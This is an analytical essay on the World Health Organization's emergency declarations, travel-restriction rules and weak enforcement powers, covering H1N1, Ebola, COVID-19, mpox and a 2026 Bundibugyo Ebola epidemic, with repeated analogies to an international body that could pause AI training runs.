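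Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder criticize WHO for letting the Emergency Committee meet in secret and for withholding its members' names until the emergency ended. Journalists then found that many members had close ties to drug companies, which profited from the demand for medicines. Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder also argue that the Secretariat stretched the criteria for phase 6 to fit a virus with low mortality.

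The pandemic announcement probably cost governments more than the PHEIC did. It had no legal force over them, but it became very expensive because several European governments had already signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine if WHO declared phase 6.

Two inquiries followed. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly questioned WHO officials and called for more openness, but its resolution did not accuse WHO of malfeasance, as Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note. A panel of outside experts that WHO convened under the IHR reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of malfeasance, though it criticised the secrecy about members' names. WHO had an interest in the panel's verdict, but even the Council of Europe's hostile inquiry did not establish corruption. The charge of overreaction also relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in late April how deadly the virus would be. The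 charge of secrecy was fair. In August 2014 WHO published the names of its Ebola committee's members at the same time as its recommendations, and Article 49 now requires it to disclose who the members are.

#### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake and acted too late. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency over Ebola more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. By then the epidemic had killed nearly 1,000 people, and it eventually killed more than 11,000.

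Leaked emails that Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal quote explain much of the delay. Senior WHO officials called a declaration "a last resort" and worried that it "could be seen as a hostile act" by the affected countries. The Director-General could legally have declared an emergency anyway, because Article 12 doesn't require the affected countries to agree. A panel that WHO commissioned to assess its response concluded in 2015 that "independent and courageous decision-making" had been absent in the early months. Chan may also have been wary of being accused of overreacting again so soon after 2009.

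Two weeks after the declaration, Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder wrote that WHO was performing well, mainly because it had become more transparent. That was a reasonable judgement of its procedures, but it did not account for the months WHO had already lost.

#### COVID-19, January 2020

The Emergency Committee first met on COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration because there were few cases abroad and there was no intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited. After visiting Beijing, he reconvened the committee on 30 January. It advised him almost unanimously to declare an emergency, and he did so that day. By then China had confirmed more than 7,700 cases, and 18 other countries had confirmed 98 between them.

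The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Jansen quotes other critics who accuse the committee more generally of letting "irrelevant considerations" and political interference delay its advice.

The week lost before the declaration probably mattered less than the month after it. WHO had issued the highest alert available under the IHR, yet the panel found that many governments spent February waiting to see what would happen. Many of them acted decisively only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. "Pandemic" had no legal meaning in the IHR at the time, but governments and the public understood the word.

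#### Mpox, 2022

In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents pointed out that very few patients had died, and some feared that an emergency would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, the group most affected. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway. By then, more than 16,000 people in some 75 countries had caught the disease.

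He was entitled to do so because Article 49 leaves the final decision to the Director-General, but no Director-General had gone against a committee's advice before. In January 2020, under the same rules, he had deferred to a committee that was more evenly divided. The criticism he received for waiting may have made him bolder. Giving the power to a single official lets WHO act when its experts cannot agree, but it also makes the outcome depend on how bold that official is.

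### Africa's own declaration

The 2022 mpox emergency brought vaccines to wealthy countries but not to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the disease was most entrenched. By 2023 a more transmissible variant was spreading there. Els Torreele, who wrote a report on mpox for the Independent Panel, said there were many warning signs but "nobody was really listening until August 2024" (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*). Torreele sees the need for a declaration as evidence that earlier efforts to stop an outbreak have failed.

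On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security", the first time it had used this power. WHO declared its second mpox PHEIC the next day. Africa CDC's declaration may have pressured WHO to act, but Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene the Emergency Committee, so WHO was already considering a declaration.

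After WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014 and the scramble for COVID-19 vaccines, African governments had good reason to want their own body that could declare a health emergency. A second such body makes it harder for one official in Geneva to hold up a warning, but it can confuse governments if the two bodies disagree. In 2024 WHO and Africa CDC agreed, and by September they had a joint response plan. However, Africa CDC's statute does not define a continental emergency or specify who decides that there is one, so its advisers had to write their own criteria during the outbreak.

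### What a declaration changes

A PHEIC has three main legal effects. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, it ends the confidentiality that Article 11 gives to a state's own notification, and it lets WHO offer that state extra help, including an assessment of whether its control measures are adequate. It does not oblige any government to act, and the state can refuse the help. According to Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, it also brings WHO no additional money.

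WHO has sometimes stretched the limits on temporary recommendations. Under Article 15, the Director-General cannot keep renewing them beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. For polio, declared an emergency in 2014, that would have been the Assembly of 2015 or at the latest 2016. Yet the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the Director-General extended them again after the committee's 45th meeting in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Article 15. In April 2021, WHO also used its COVID-19 recommendations to urge governments to regulate markets that sell wild animals, a long-term policy rather than an emergency measure. Episodes like these might lead states considering an AI authority to set tighter limits on how long its emergency powers last.

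A declaration could have more effect if national laws attached consequences to it. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a review in *The Lancet*, found that only 16% of the states it covered (about eight) mentioned a PHEIC anywhere in their legislation, while 37.5% (18) mentioned a pandemic. These counts assume a sample of 48 states, as in the title. The abstract says 28, but that is almost certainly an error, since 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number.

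These figures do not show whether governments act on WHO's declarations. A health minister can use general emergency powers after a declaration even if the law never mentions one, and a law that does mention a PHEIC may attach no consequence to it. But in most of these countries a PHEIC evidently triggers nothing by itself. The vaccine contracts of 2009 had the automatic effect that these laws lack. Governments that wanted an international declaration to stop a training run could create a similar effect, for example by licensing developers on the condition that they pause after a declaration.

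### Whether an advisory act is a form of power

Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder argue that WHO has real authority in an emergency even though it can only recommend, because governments treat its declarations and advice as the authoritative guide to containing an outbreak. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, defines an institution's authority as the ability to induce others to defer to it, whether or not it can force them. Heath considers WHO's power significant but warns against overstating it, because WHO is short of money and means of enforcement. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal judge a non-binding decision by whether it actually harms a state's interests, which has to be checked case by case.

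The Toronto episode supports their side, because Canada thought WHO's advice damaging enough to fight even though it was not binding. In 2014, too, WHO officials hesitated to declare an emergency because they expected this to hurt the countries concerned. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal describe a growing view, among governments and inside WHO, that a PHEIC is a punishment.

Those who consider the mechanism weak look instead at how other governments respond. *The Lancet*'s review concludes that because the term rarely appears in national law, it gives "a weakened picture" of the whole mechanism. Governments' inaction in February 2020 is stronger evidence, because it shows what they did rather than what their laws say.

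The two sides are largely describing different effects. A declaration tends to harm the country it names, but is much less reliable at getting other countries to help or to follow WHO's advice. This combination is bad for disease control because the country harmed is usually the outbreak's first victim and may have done nothing wrong.

Heath also worries that a body of experts ends up making political decisions that it can defend on neither scientific nor political grounds. The hesitations over Ebola are an example, because knowledge of viruses does not qualify anyone to predict a trade ban or a diplomatic quarrel. AI experts would face the same difficulty if they had to judge both whether a model was dangerous and whether the danger justified the economic and military consequences of a halt. One remedy Heath proposes is "forced dissent", meaning procedures that bring disagreement into the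 open. The IHR already allow members of the Review Committee, a slower panel that advises on amendments, to attach dissenting opinions to its reports, but they give members of the Emergency Committee no such right.

Any financial harm from a declaration about a training run would at least fall on the developer creating the danger. Investors, insurers and customers might react even if governments did not. But the developer's home state would probably be the United States or China, which might press for the declaration to be withdrawn. Canada, a far less powerful country, got WHO to withdraw its travel advice about Toronto within a week.

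## Travel restrictions imposed against WHO advice

In 2003 WHO advised travellers to stay away from Toronto, and Canada objected. Since 2005 the usual disagreement has been that WHO advises governments to keep their borders open and many restrict travel anyway. The IHR allow this on certain conditions, and how often governments meet them is a good test of what non-binding emergency advice can achieve.

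### What WHO can recommend

Once a PHEIC exists, Article 15 requires the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations. These can be addressed to the country with the outbreak, other countries, or both. Under Article 16, WHO can also issue standing recommendations for a risk that persists after an emergency or never amounted to one. A Review Committee advises on these instead of an Emergency Committee. WHO issued its first standing recommendations in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox, a few months after ending both emergencies.

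Before making any recommendation, the Director-General must consider the factors listed in Article 17. These include the views of the states directly concerned, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and whether a milder measure would protect people equally well.

Article 18 lists the recommendations WHO can make. For travellers, they range from no measures, through checks on travel history and vaccination, to quarantine and refusal of entry. WHO sometimes recommends travel restrictions itself. In May 2026, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda to stop Ebola patients and their contacts from travelling abroad. The restrictions WHO usually objects to are those on everyone else from the affected country, nearly all of whom are healthy.

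### When a state may go further

Article 43 allows a state to take additional health measures, meaning measures that go beyond WHO's advice, on these conditions:

- The measure must protect health at least as well as WHO's advice would.
- The state must base it on scientific principles and on the available evidence of a risk. If there is too little evidence, it can use other available information, including WHO's.
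- The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative that would achieve the "appropriate level of health protection".
- If the measure significantly interferes with traffic, the state must tell WHO within 48 hours of introducing it and give its public health reasons. Significant interference generally means refusing entry or departure to travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours.
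- The state must review the measure within three months.

WHO passes the state's reasons on to other governments. Article 43 also lets it ask the state to reconsider the measure, but the state can refuse. In Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), the legal researcher Reza Khabook overstates this power by writing that a state must revise or remove a measure that WHO finds unjustified. A country harmed by a measure can also ask for talks with the government that imposed it.

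WHO's advice is not binding, so a state that bans flights against that advice breaks the IHR only if the ban fails one of the conditions above. Failing to notify is the easier breach to prove, because it depends only on whether WHO received a notice in time.

It is much harder to prove that a ban is unjustified. The IHR do not specify who decides what level of protection is "appropriate", so a government that will not tolerate a single imported case can argue that only a ban would achieve the level it has chosen. However, Habibi, Burci and colleagues argued in *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that many of the early restrictions on travellers from China were unlawful. Research cited on Völkerrechtsblog finds that the drafters of Article 43 meant it to prevent discriminatory and disproportionate measures.

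No international court has settled the matter. The critics' argument seems strongest against bans that depend on a traveller's passport, because an infected citizen is as dangerous as an infected foreigner. It is weaker against a quarantine that applies to everyone who has been near the outbreak.

### How many states exceed the advice

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the Emergency Committee repeatedly advised against general bans on travel and trade. According to HCPLive's *WHO Announces Update on Ebola Outbreak*, the committee reasoned that isolating the affected countries would damage their economies and make it harder to get aid to them. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that 58 countries, about three in ten, exceeded or disregarded the advice. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had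 recently been in a country with widespread transmission. The panel that WHO commissioned to assess its own response found a similar share, nearly a quarter of member states. Neither figure shows how many governments had notified WHO.

When the Director-General declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, WHO did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade. By 7 February it had identified 72 states with travel restrictions, partly from official statements and news reports. Only 23 of them had officially reported their measures to WHO. A few of the other 49 may still have been within the 48 hours allowed for reporting, or had measures too mild to require a report, but most had probably ignored the duty. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported significant restrictions. By late April every country was restricting travel in some way, according to the UN's tourism agency.

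WHO appears not to have published a count of the countries that restricted travel during the 2026 Ebola epidemic. WHO (2026) stated in June that it was monitoring travel and trade measures and verifying them where necessary, and in WHO's *Ebola outbreak in Africa* its European office describes sending member states updates on them. The available count comes from Riskline, a private travel-risk firm, which had found 22 countries with entry bans, quarantines, visa suspensions, border closures or similar measures by 15 June, according to TravelPulse's *New Ebola Outbreak Map Tracks Global Travel Restrictions and Health Measures*.

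| Emergency | States exceeding WHO's advice | Counted by | Reported to WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014–16 | 58 over the epidemic | Rhymer and Speare | No figure |
| COVID-19 | 72 by 7 February 2020 | WHO | 23 |
| Ebola, 2026 | 22 by 15 June 2026 | Riskline | No figure |

These counts use different definitions and cover different lengths of time, so they do not show that compliance improved in 2026. The latest count is also out of date, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait announced bans after 15 June. In both Ebola epidemics, most states imposed no restrictions beyond those WHO advised, but many of them receive few travellers from the affected region and gave up little by following the advice.

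### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

#### Detection and declaration

The epidemic is the first PHEIC under the amended IHR. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. Bundibugyo virus killed 30% and 50% of patients in its two previous outbreaks and still has no approved vaccine or treatment.

According to *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response*, WHO received reports on 5 May 2026 of unexplained deaths, including deaths of health workers, in Mongbwalu, in Congo's Ituri province. On 14 May Congo's national laboratory tested 13 blood samples from another part of the province, and on 15 May it found Bundibugyo virus in eight of them. Congo and Uganda both declared outbreaks the same day.

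The virus had been spreading undetected for several weeks. CBS News reports that confirmation came late because laboratories were testing for a more common type of Ebola. GeneXpert, a widely used rapid-testing machine, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. Völkerrechtsblog also blames cuts in US aid, which put thousands of community health workers out of work. These workers had watched for outbreaks, and without them American officials did not learn of this one until it had crossed a border. WHO thanked both governments for their frankness, and as in Guinea in 2014, the main problem seems to have been ignorance rather than concealment.

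The Director-General declared the emergency on 17 May, 12 days after the first reports reached WHO, when the size of the outbreak was still very uncertain. He also decided that the event was not a pandemic emergency. WHO reasoned that eight positives among 13 samples pointed to many undetected cases, and noted that two patients in Kampala, Uganda's capital, had no apparent link to each other.

WHO advised that day that "No country should close its borders". It said governments usually adopt travel restrictions out of fear, and warned that the restrictions drive people to unmonitored crossings. *CAPSCA Statement Ebola* (2026), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, repeated the advice and noted that the virus does not spread through the air or by casual contact. The formal recommendations of 22 May were milder, stating that flight suspensions and entry bans were not recommended "at the time",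 which left WHO room to change its advice.

#### The bans

The United States announced restrictions on travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on 18 May, one day after the declaration, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). It had left WHO in January, but otherwise behaved much as several remaining members did. The ban applied to foreigners, while Americans without symptoms could still fly home. The US government also arranged to build a quarantine centre solely for Americans at a military base in Kenya, but Kenya's High Court suspended the plan.

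Canada suspended immigration documents for 90 days for residents of the same three countries, citing the football World Cup, which it was co-hosting. On 26 May it added a 21-day quarantine for people arriving from those countries.

Countries near the outbreak also restricted travel. Al Jazeera's *Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that in late May Uganda suspended direct flights to and from Congo and halted buses and passenger boats for four weeks, but let freight through. Congo grounded most flights to and from Bunia, one of the worst-affected cities. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been in Congo in the previous 30 days. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that on 30 May Tedros urged governments to reconsider such measures.

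Governments imposed new bans anyway. The United Arab Emirates barred arrivals from the three countries in early June, according to The National's *Ebola virus* (2026). On 25 June, Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to people from those countries and barred travellers who had been there in the previous 21 days. It also forbade its own citizens to go there, according to allAfrica's *Saudi Arabia Suspends Travel to DRC, Uganda and South Sudan* (2026).

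In July the United States extended its restrictions to some of its own citizens, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). By November, nobody who had been in Congo in the previous 21 days could board a flight to the United States, according to The Rio Times' *Anyone Who Was in Congo Can't Fly to the US* (2026). The November rule was harsher than the May rule but easier to defend scientifically, because it depended on where people had been rather than their nationality.

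*Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* finds that European governments, by contrast, relied largely on monitoring travellers according to their exposure and quickly isolating the sick, rather than on routine border screening.

#### August to December

Uganda contained its outbreak at 20 confirmed cases, and WHO recognised its end on 27 August. Congo did not contain its epidemic, which by late August was the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, according to WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026). The table gives Congo's running totals, which come from WHO except for the 1 July figures, taken from *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response*, and the 23 September figures, taken from *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*.

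| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 676 | 136 |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 |
| 23 August | 5,584 | 2,680 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The Emergency Committee met again on 18 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee praised Uganda and considered the epidemic's growth in Congo "of grave concern". Tedros kept the PHEIC in force and issued new recommendations on 24 August. He did the same after a third meeting on 17 November.

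In its November recommendations, WHO asked other countries to take targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed, without interfering unnecessarily with flights, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). This moved WHO slightly closer to the more cautious governments, since in May it had considered entry screening outside the affected region unnecessary.

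By then the virus had reached two more countries. Kenya confirmed its first case on 6 October, in a traveller who had come from Congo through Uganda. WHO promptly advised Kenya not to close its borders, as allAfrica's *WHO Urges Kenya to Avoid Border Closures, Prioritise Screening and Contact Tracing* (2026) reported. Another traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive on arrival in Nigeria. In response, Uganda barred people who had been in Congo from transiting through Uganda, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026).

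Kenya's outbreak stopped at nine confirmed cases, all traceable to the first patient, with none after 19 October. Saudi Arabia nevertheless imposed restrictions on Kenya. In a 3 November statement carried by allAfrica, *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026), Africa CDC called on Saudi Arabia to lift them. It pointed out that France had also had an imported case, and objected to treating countries with comparable risks differently.

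On 2 December Kuwait banned foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days (Al Amir, 2026, *Kuwait bans travellers from three Ebola-affected countries*). Uganda's outbreak had been over for three months, and WHO's counts include no confirmed cases in South Sudan, though Kuwait could argue that both countries border Congo and that the virus might be spreading there unnoticed. The ban did not cover Kenya or Nigeria, which had reported cases only weeks earlier, so it is hard to see how it matched the evidence available in December.

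### Whether travel restrictions slow an outbreak

A travel ban does not have to stop every infected traveller to be useful. It can also give a country time to prepare. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that the number of infected people trying to travel doubles every D days, and that a restriction stops a fraction r of them. The number who get through then reaches any given level later than it otherwise would, by

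delay = D × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / (1 − r))

Halving travel therefore delays a virus's arrival by one doubling time. In June 2026 Congo's confirmed cases doubled about every 19 days, though part of the rise came from a backlog of tests. At that rate, stopping 60% of infected travellers would delay arrival by about 25 days, and stopping 90% by about 63. For a virus that doubles every five days, as COVID-19 did in some places early on, stopping 90% would delay arrival by only 17 days.

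More detailed models give results of the same order. Poletto, Gomes and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the impact of travel restrictions on international spread of the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic*, simulated the actual cuts in air traffic that summer and found that they delayed the risk of spread to new countries by only a few weeks. Mateus, Otete and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, reviewed 23 studies and found that restrictions delayed spread by a few days to four months but reduced the number of cases by less than 3%.

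Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, modelled the closure of Wuhan. The closure delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. In the model, even a lasting 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China made only a modest difference unless countries also reduced transmission at home.

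The best case for defying WHO comes from New Zealand, which closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and put returning citizens in quarantine. By the middle of 2021, fewer than 30 people there had died of COVID-19. As a group of remote islands, New Zealand had unusual advantages, and it combined the closure with a strict lockdown. But strictly following WHO's early advice would have meant giving up a policy that saved many lives. WHO conceded in late February 2020 that restrictions could be justified at the start of an outbreak to gain time, even if only a few days. Its claim in May 2026 that such measures "have no basis in science" is therefore too sweeping.

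For Ebola, a travel ban benefits a distant country much less. Patients are not infectious until they have symptoms, and the virus spreads through direct contact with bodily fluids, so a prepared hospital can usually stop an imported case from spreading widely. France had one case and no further spread, so a ban might have prevented that case but would have prevented little else.

Neighbouring countries face a greater risk, and Uganda's experience can support arguments for and against closing borders. Uganda had confirmed 19 cases by 10 June, soon after it closed its border crossings to passengers, and it confirmed only one more while Congo's total rose from hundreds to thousands. But Uganda was also following up hundreds of contacts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the closure from that of the contact tracing. Enria, Akello and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Considerations* that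 the closures reduced movement across the border without ending it, and pushed people towards less secure crossings.

WHO's preferred alternative, screening, has limits too. In the third week of August, officials in the affected region screened about 248,000 to 319,000 travellers a day and raised 28 alerts over six days. A temperature check cannot detect an infected person who has no symptoms yet, and symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear. A 21-day quarantine, like Canada's, can catch such a person. The legal question under Article 43 is whether daily health checks at home, which many European countries preferred, would protect people well enough. For Ebola they probably would, if officials can stay in touch with each traveller.

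### Whether the bans deter reporting and hinder the response

WHO and African governments argue that travel bans punish countries for being open. A government that expects a ban has a reason to stay silent about an outbreak, as the reporting model predicts and as South Africa complained over Omicron. In July 2026 Africa CDC's head, Jean Kaseya, asked the US health secretary in a letter to lift the restrictions on Uganda, and told an African Union meeting that countries should not be punished for being transparent. allAfrica's *Africa CDC Urges U.S. to Lift Uganda Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026) reports that Ugandan officials blamed the restrictions for losses in tourism, business travel and investment. The United States still had the restrictions in place three weeks after Uganda's last new case.

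The argument is plausible, but there is no clear evidence for it yet from the 2026 epidemic. Kenya confirmed and announced its first case in October, even though it had watched governments impose bans on its neighbours for five months. Nigeria's case also became public quickly. Both countries had good reason to expect that others would find out, because the patients had travelled internationally. If any government has successfully hidden a case, it would be missing from this evidence. The Saudi restrictions may matter more for the next country to detect a case, which has seen what happened to Kenya.

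The second argument is that bans slow the people and supplies needed to fight the outbreak. Tedros complained of disrupted supply chains, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sharp decline in number of suspected Ebola Bundibugyo virus cases*. This surely happens to some extent. But WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed the main constraints on its work in December as insecurity, shortages of resources and transport, poor mobile networks, population movement, and frightened or displaced communities, and the list did not include foreign travel bans. A lack of money may be a larger problem than restricted flights, since Africa CDC estimated in November that donors had paid out only about 1 billion of the 3 billion they had pledged.

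Some of the most direct obstacles came from inside the region. In August the M23 rebels, who control part of eastern Congo, announced restrictions on movement to and from government-held areas with Ebola. The IHR bind only states, so WHO could not accuse the rebels of breaching them. In November, Uganda restricted the movement of humanitarian workers as part of new controls in 34 districts near the border, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Restricts Cross-Border Movement, Public Gatherings Amid Ebola Threat* (2026).

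### Who pays when a government follows the advice

When a government bans travellers from a country with a distant outbreak, most of the harm falls on that country. Airlines and separated families also lose something, but voters at home see their leaders acting to protect them. If the government follows WHO's advice and a traveller then brings in the disease, its critics will blame it for leaving the border open. These incentives explain governments' defiance of WHO better than any dispute over epidemiology does.

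WHO gets more cooperation when it asks a country to protect its own people. It advised Congo and Uganda to consider postponing mass gatherings, and Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. Both countries also screened huge numbers of travellers. These measures were expensive and unpopular, but the two governments had the most to lose if the virus spread.

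Advice to pause an AI training run would have something in common with each kind of request. A pause would hurt a domestic developer that the government may regard as a national asset, but continuing the run could endanger everyone, including people in that country. A government that believed its citizens were at risk might cooperate, as Uganda did over Martyrs' Day. One that doubted the danger would have a stronger motive to refuse than Canada or Saudi Arabia had over Ebola, because complying would mean giving up an economic or military advantage.

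If states copied Article 43's conditions for AI, a government that let a training run continue would have to notify the international body, explain why, and show from scientific evidence that its own safeguards protected people at least as well as a pause. The last condition would be hard to enforce, as it is for travel bans, unless states agreed on who should judge it. Notification could still be useful, because other governments would learn that the run was going ahead and why. But in February 2020, fewer than a third of the states restricting travel had officially reported it, even though their bans were already public and a report would have taken almost no effort. A training run is much easier to keep secret than a travel ban, which a government has to announce to airlines and travellers for it to work.

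## Inspection and penalties: WHO compared with nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

An authority looking for a hidden outbreak or a secret training run may have to send inspectors. WHO has no right to send them, and it cannot punish a government that keeps it out. States have given stronger powers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

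### What WHO can do when a state refuses

When a government will not cooperate, WHO can ask again, offer help, publish what it knows, or try to mediate between that government and others. WHO went about as far as it could in 2019, when it publicly reported that Tanzania had refused to share test results.

The definitions in Article 1 of the IHR show how little outside checking states agreed to. Verification in arms control means that an outsider checks a government's claims, but in the IHR it means that a state gives WHO information confirming the status of an event on its own territory. "Inspection" in the IHR means that a country's own officials examine baggage, cargo, vehicles or facilities. WHO's experts can enter a country only by invitation, even to certify that an airport meets the IHR's standards.

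The IHR contain no penalties either, and the committee that the 2024 amendments created to support implementation is "non-punitive". The experts who reviewed the IHR after the H1N1 pandemic called the "lack of enforceable sanctions" the regulations' most important structural shortcoming. Yet they recommended only that WHO try to shame states that imposed excessive measures, as the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti (2020) notes in *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* WHO's constitution does let the Assembly suspend a member's voting rights for unpaid dues or in "other exceptional circumstances". The Assembly suspended South Africa's voting rights in 1964 over apartheid, but it has apparently never suspended any state's over an outbreak.

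WHO is also reluctant to shame states that ignore its rules. *WHO's Legal Mandate Is Weak In Responding To COVID-19 Emergency* (Lustig Vijay, 2020) reports a discussion from early in the pandemic, when 28 countries had restricted exports of essential goods against WHO's guidance. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former chief lawyer, complained that WHO resisted naming and shaming and that states could ignore the rules "with impunity". Steven Solomon, then a WHO lawyer, answered that only the member states could give WHO a mandate to enforce compliance.

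Money is part of the explanation, because a large member can punish WHO much more easily than WHO can punish it. About 82% of WHO's funding came from voluntary contributions, so the governments it might criticise were also its donors. The week before that discussion, the United States had suspended funding worth about 15% of WHO's budget.

### Access by consent: China, 2020–21

On 28 January 2020 Tedros and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that WHO would send international experts to study the new coronavirus. The joint mission to China began 19 days later, on 16 February, and lasted nine days. A WHO official and a Chinese official jointly led the mission, whose 25 members came from WHO, China and seven other countries. Only some of them went to Wuhan, near the end.

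The mission gathered useful information about how the virus spread within households and how Chinese hospitals treated patients, and it warned other governments to prepare at once. But it did not investigate how officials had handled the first weeks of the outbreak or where the virus had come from. *The New York Times* later reported that WHO had agreed in advance to leave these subjects alone. China gave outsiders access to the response it was proud of, but not to matters that could embarrass it.

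A second study examined the origin of the virus. The World Health Assembly asked for it in May 2020, and WHO and China settled its terms in July. The international team reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and spent half of its four weeks there in quarantine. Its 17 members worked with 17 Chinese experts, who had already done much of the research. The foreign experts asked for the raw records of 174 patients from December 2019 but received only summaries.

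The joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The day it was published, Tedros said the team had had trouble getting raw data and the laboratory theory needed more investigation. Fourteen governments, including the United States, also expressed concern. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected it. An expert group that WHO set up to continue the work reported in June 2025 that China still had not supplied many early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the laboratories' research and safety. The group thought the available evidence favoured an animal origin but could not rule out an accident.

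China maintains that it has cooperated and that the joint report settled the laboratory question. Governments often resist foreign audits on principle, so China's refusals do not prove that it is hiding an accident. The refusals show that a state can use its consent to decide what an investigation covers, when it starts and who sees the data. The delay alone would make this method useless for halting a training run, because WHO took over a year to get its team to Wuhan and even the longest runs should last only about nine months.

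### A dispute procedure that states do not use

Under Article 56 of the IHR, two states that disagree about the rules must first negotiate or use some other peaceful means, such as mediation. If that fails, they can agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, who tries to settle it. The last step is binding arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, but only between states that have accepted it. Disputes between a state and WHO go to the World Health Assembly.

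No state had accepted compulsory arbitration when *Mending Dispute Resolution under the International Health Regulations* (Hoffman, Habibi and colleagues, 2022) was published. The older rules were stricter on paper. From 1951 until the 2005 revision, they let one state take another to the International Court of Justice without any further consent, but no state ever did. In the best-known complaint, in 1970, Turkey objected to Bulgaria's and Romania's measures against cholera. Both countries had lifted all their measures by the time the parties attended a hearing at WHO.

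States do bring legal cases in other fields. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members accept its dispute procedure when they join, has settled more than 260 disputes. When countries blocked pork imports from Mexico, Canada and the United States during the H1N1 pandemic, the three exporters complained to the WTO rather than to WHO.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest several reasons why states avoid bringing health cases. Arbitration can cost millions of euros and is so slow that the disputed measure may have ended before a ruling. Governments may also hesitate to enforce duties they could fail to meet themselves. The last reason seems particularly important, because even very large losses have not led to a case. India lost up to $1.7 billion in the 1994 plague outbreak, partly because of travel restrictions, and did not sue.

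The proposed remedy has three stages. An independent expert would give a non-binding opinion within two to five days, a panel could issue a binding decision three to six months after hearing the case, and states could then go to court or arbitration. In a dispute over an AI training run, only the expert's opinion would reliably come in time.

### Whether WHO needs powers to compel

Benvenisti traces these weaknesses to a mistake in WHO's design. He distinguishes coordination problems from cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a common unit of measurement, states only need to agree on a rule, because nobody gains by departing from it. In a cooperation problem, each state gains by cheating whatever the others do. For example, a country on a shared lake saves money by dumping its sewage while its neighbours pay to treat theirs. Rules that address cooperation problems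 therefore need monitoring and enforcement.

WHO's founders treated global health as a coordination problem because they assumed governments would follow good medical advice. But governments can cheat by hiding outbreaks, hoarding equipment or closing borders. Cooperation is easiest when states deal with a single narrow issue, face it often and are equally vulnerable. Pandemics, however, affect trade, travel and politics all at once, threaten some countries much more than others, and are rare. Benvenisti cites an official US estimate that the chance of an influenza pandemic is 4% a year, so a government that cheats may not need its neighbours' goodwill again for decades. He concludes that a health authority needs independent information and the means to enforce its rules.

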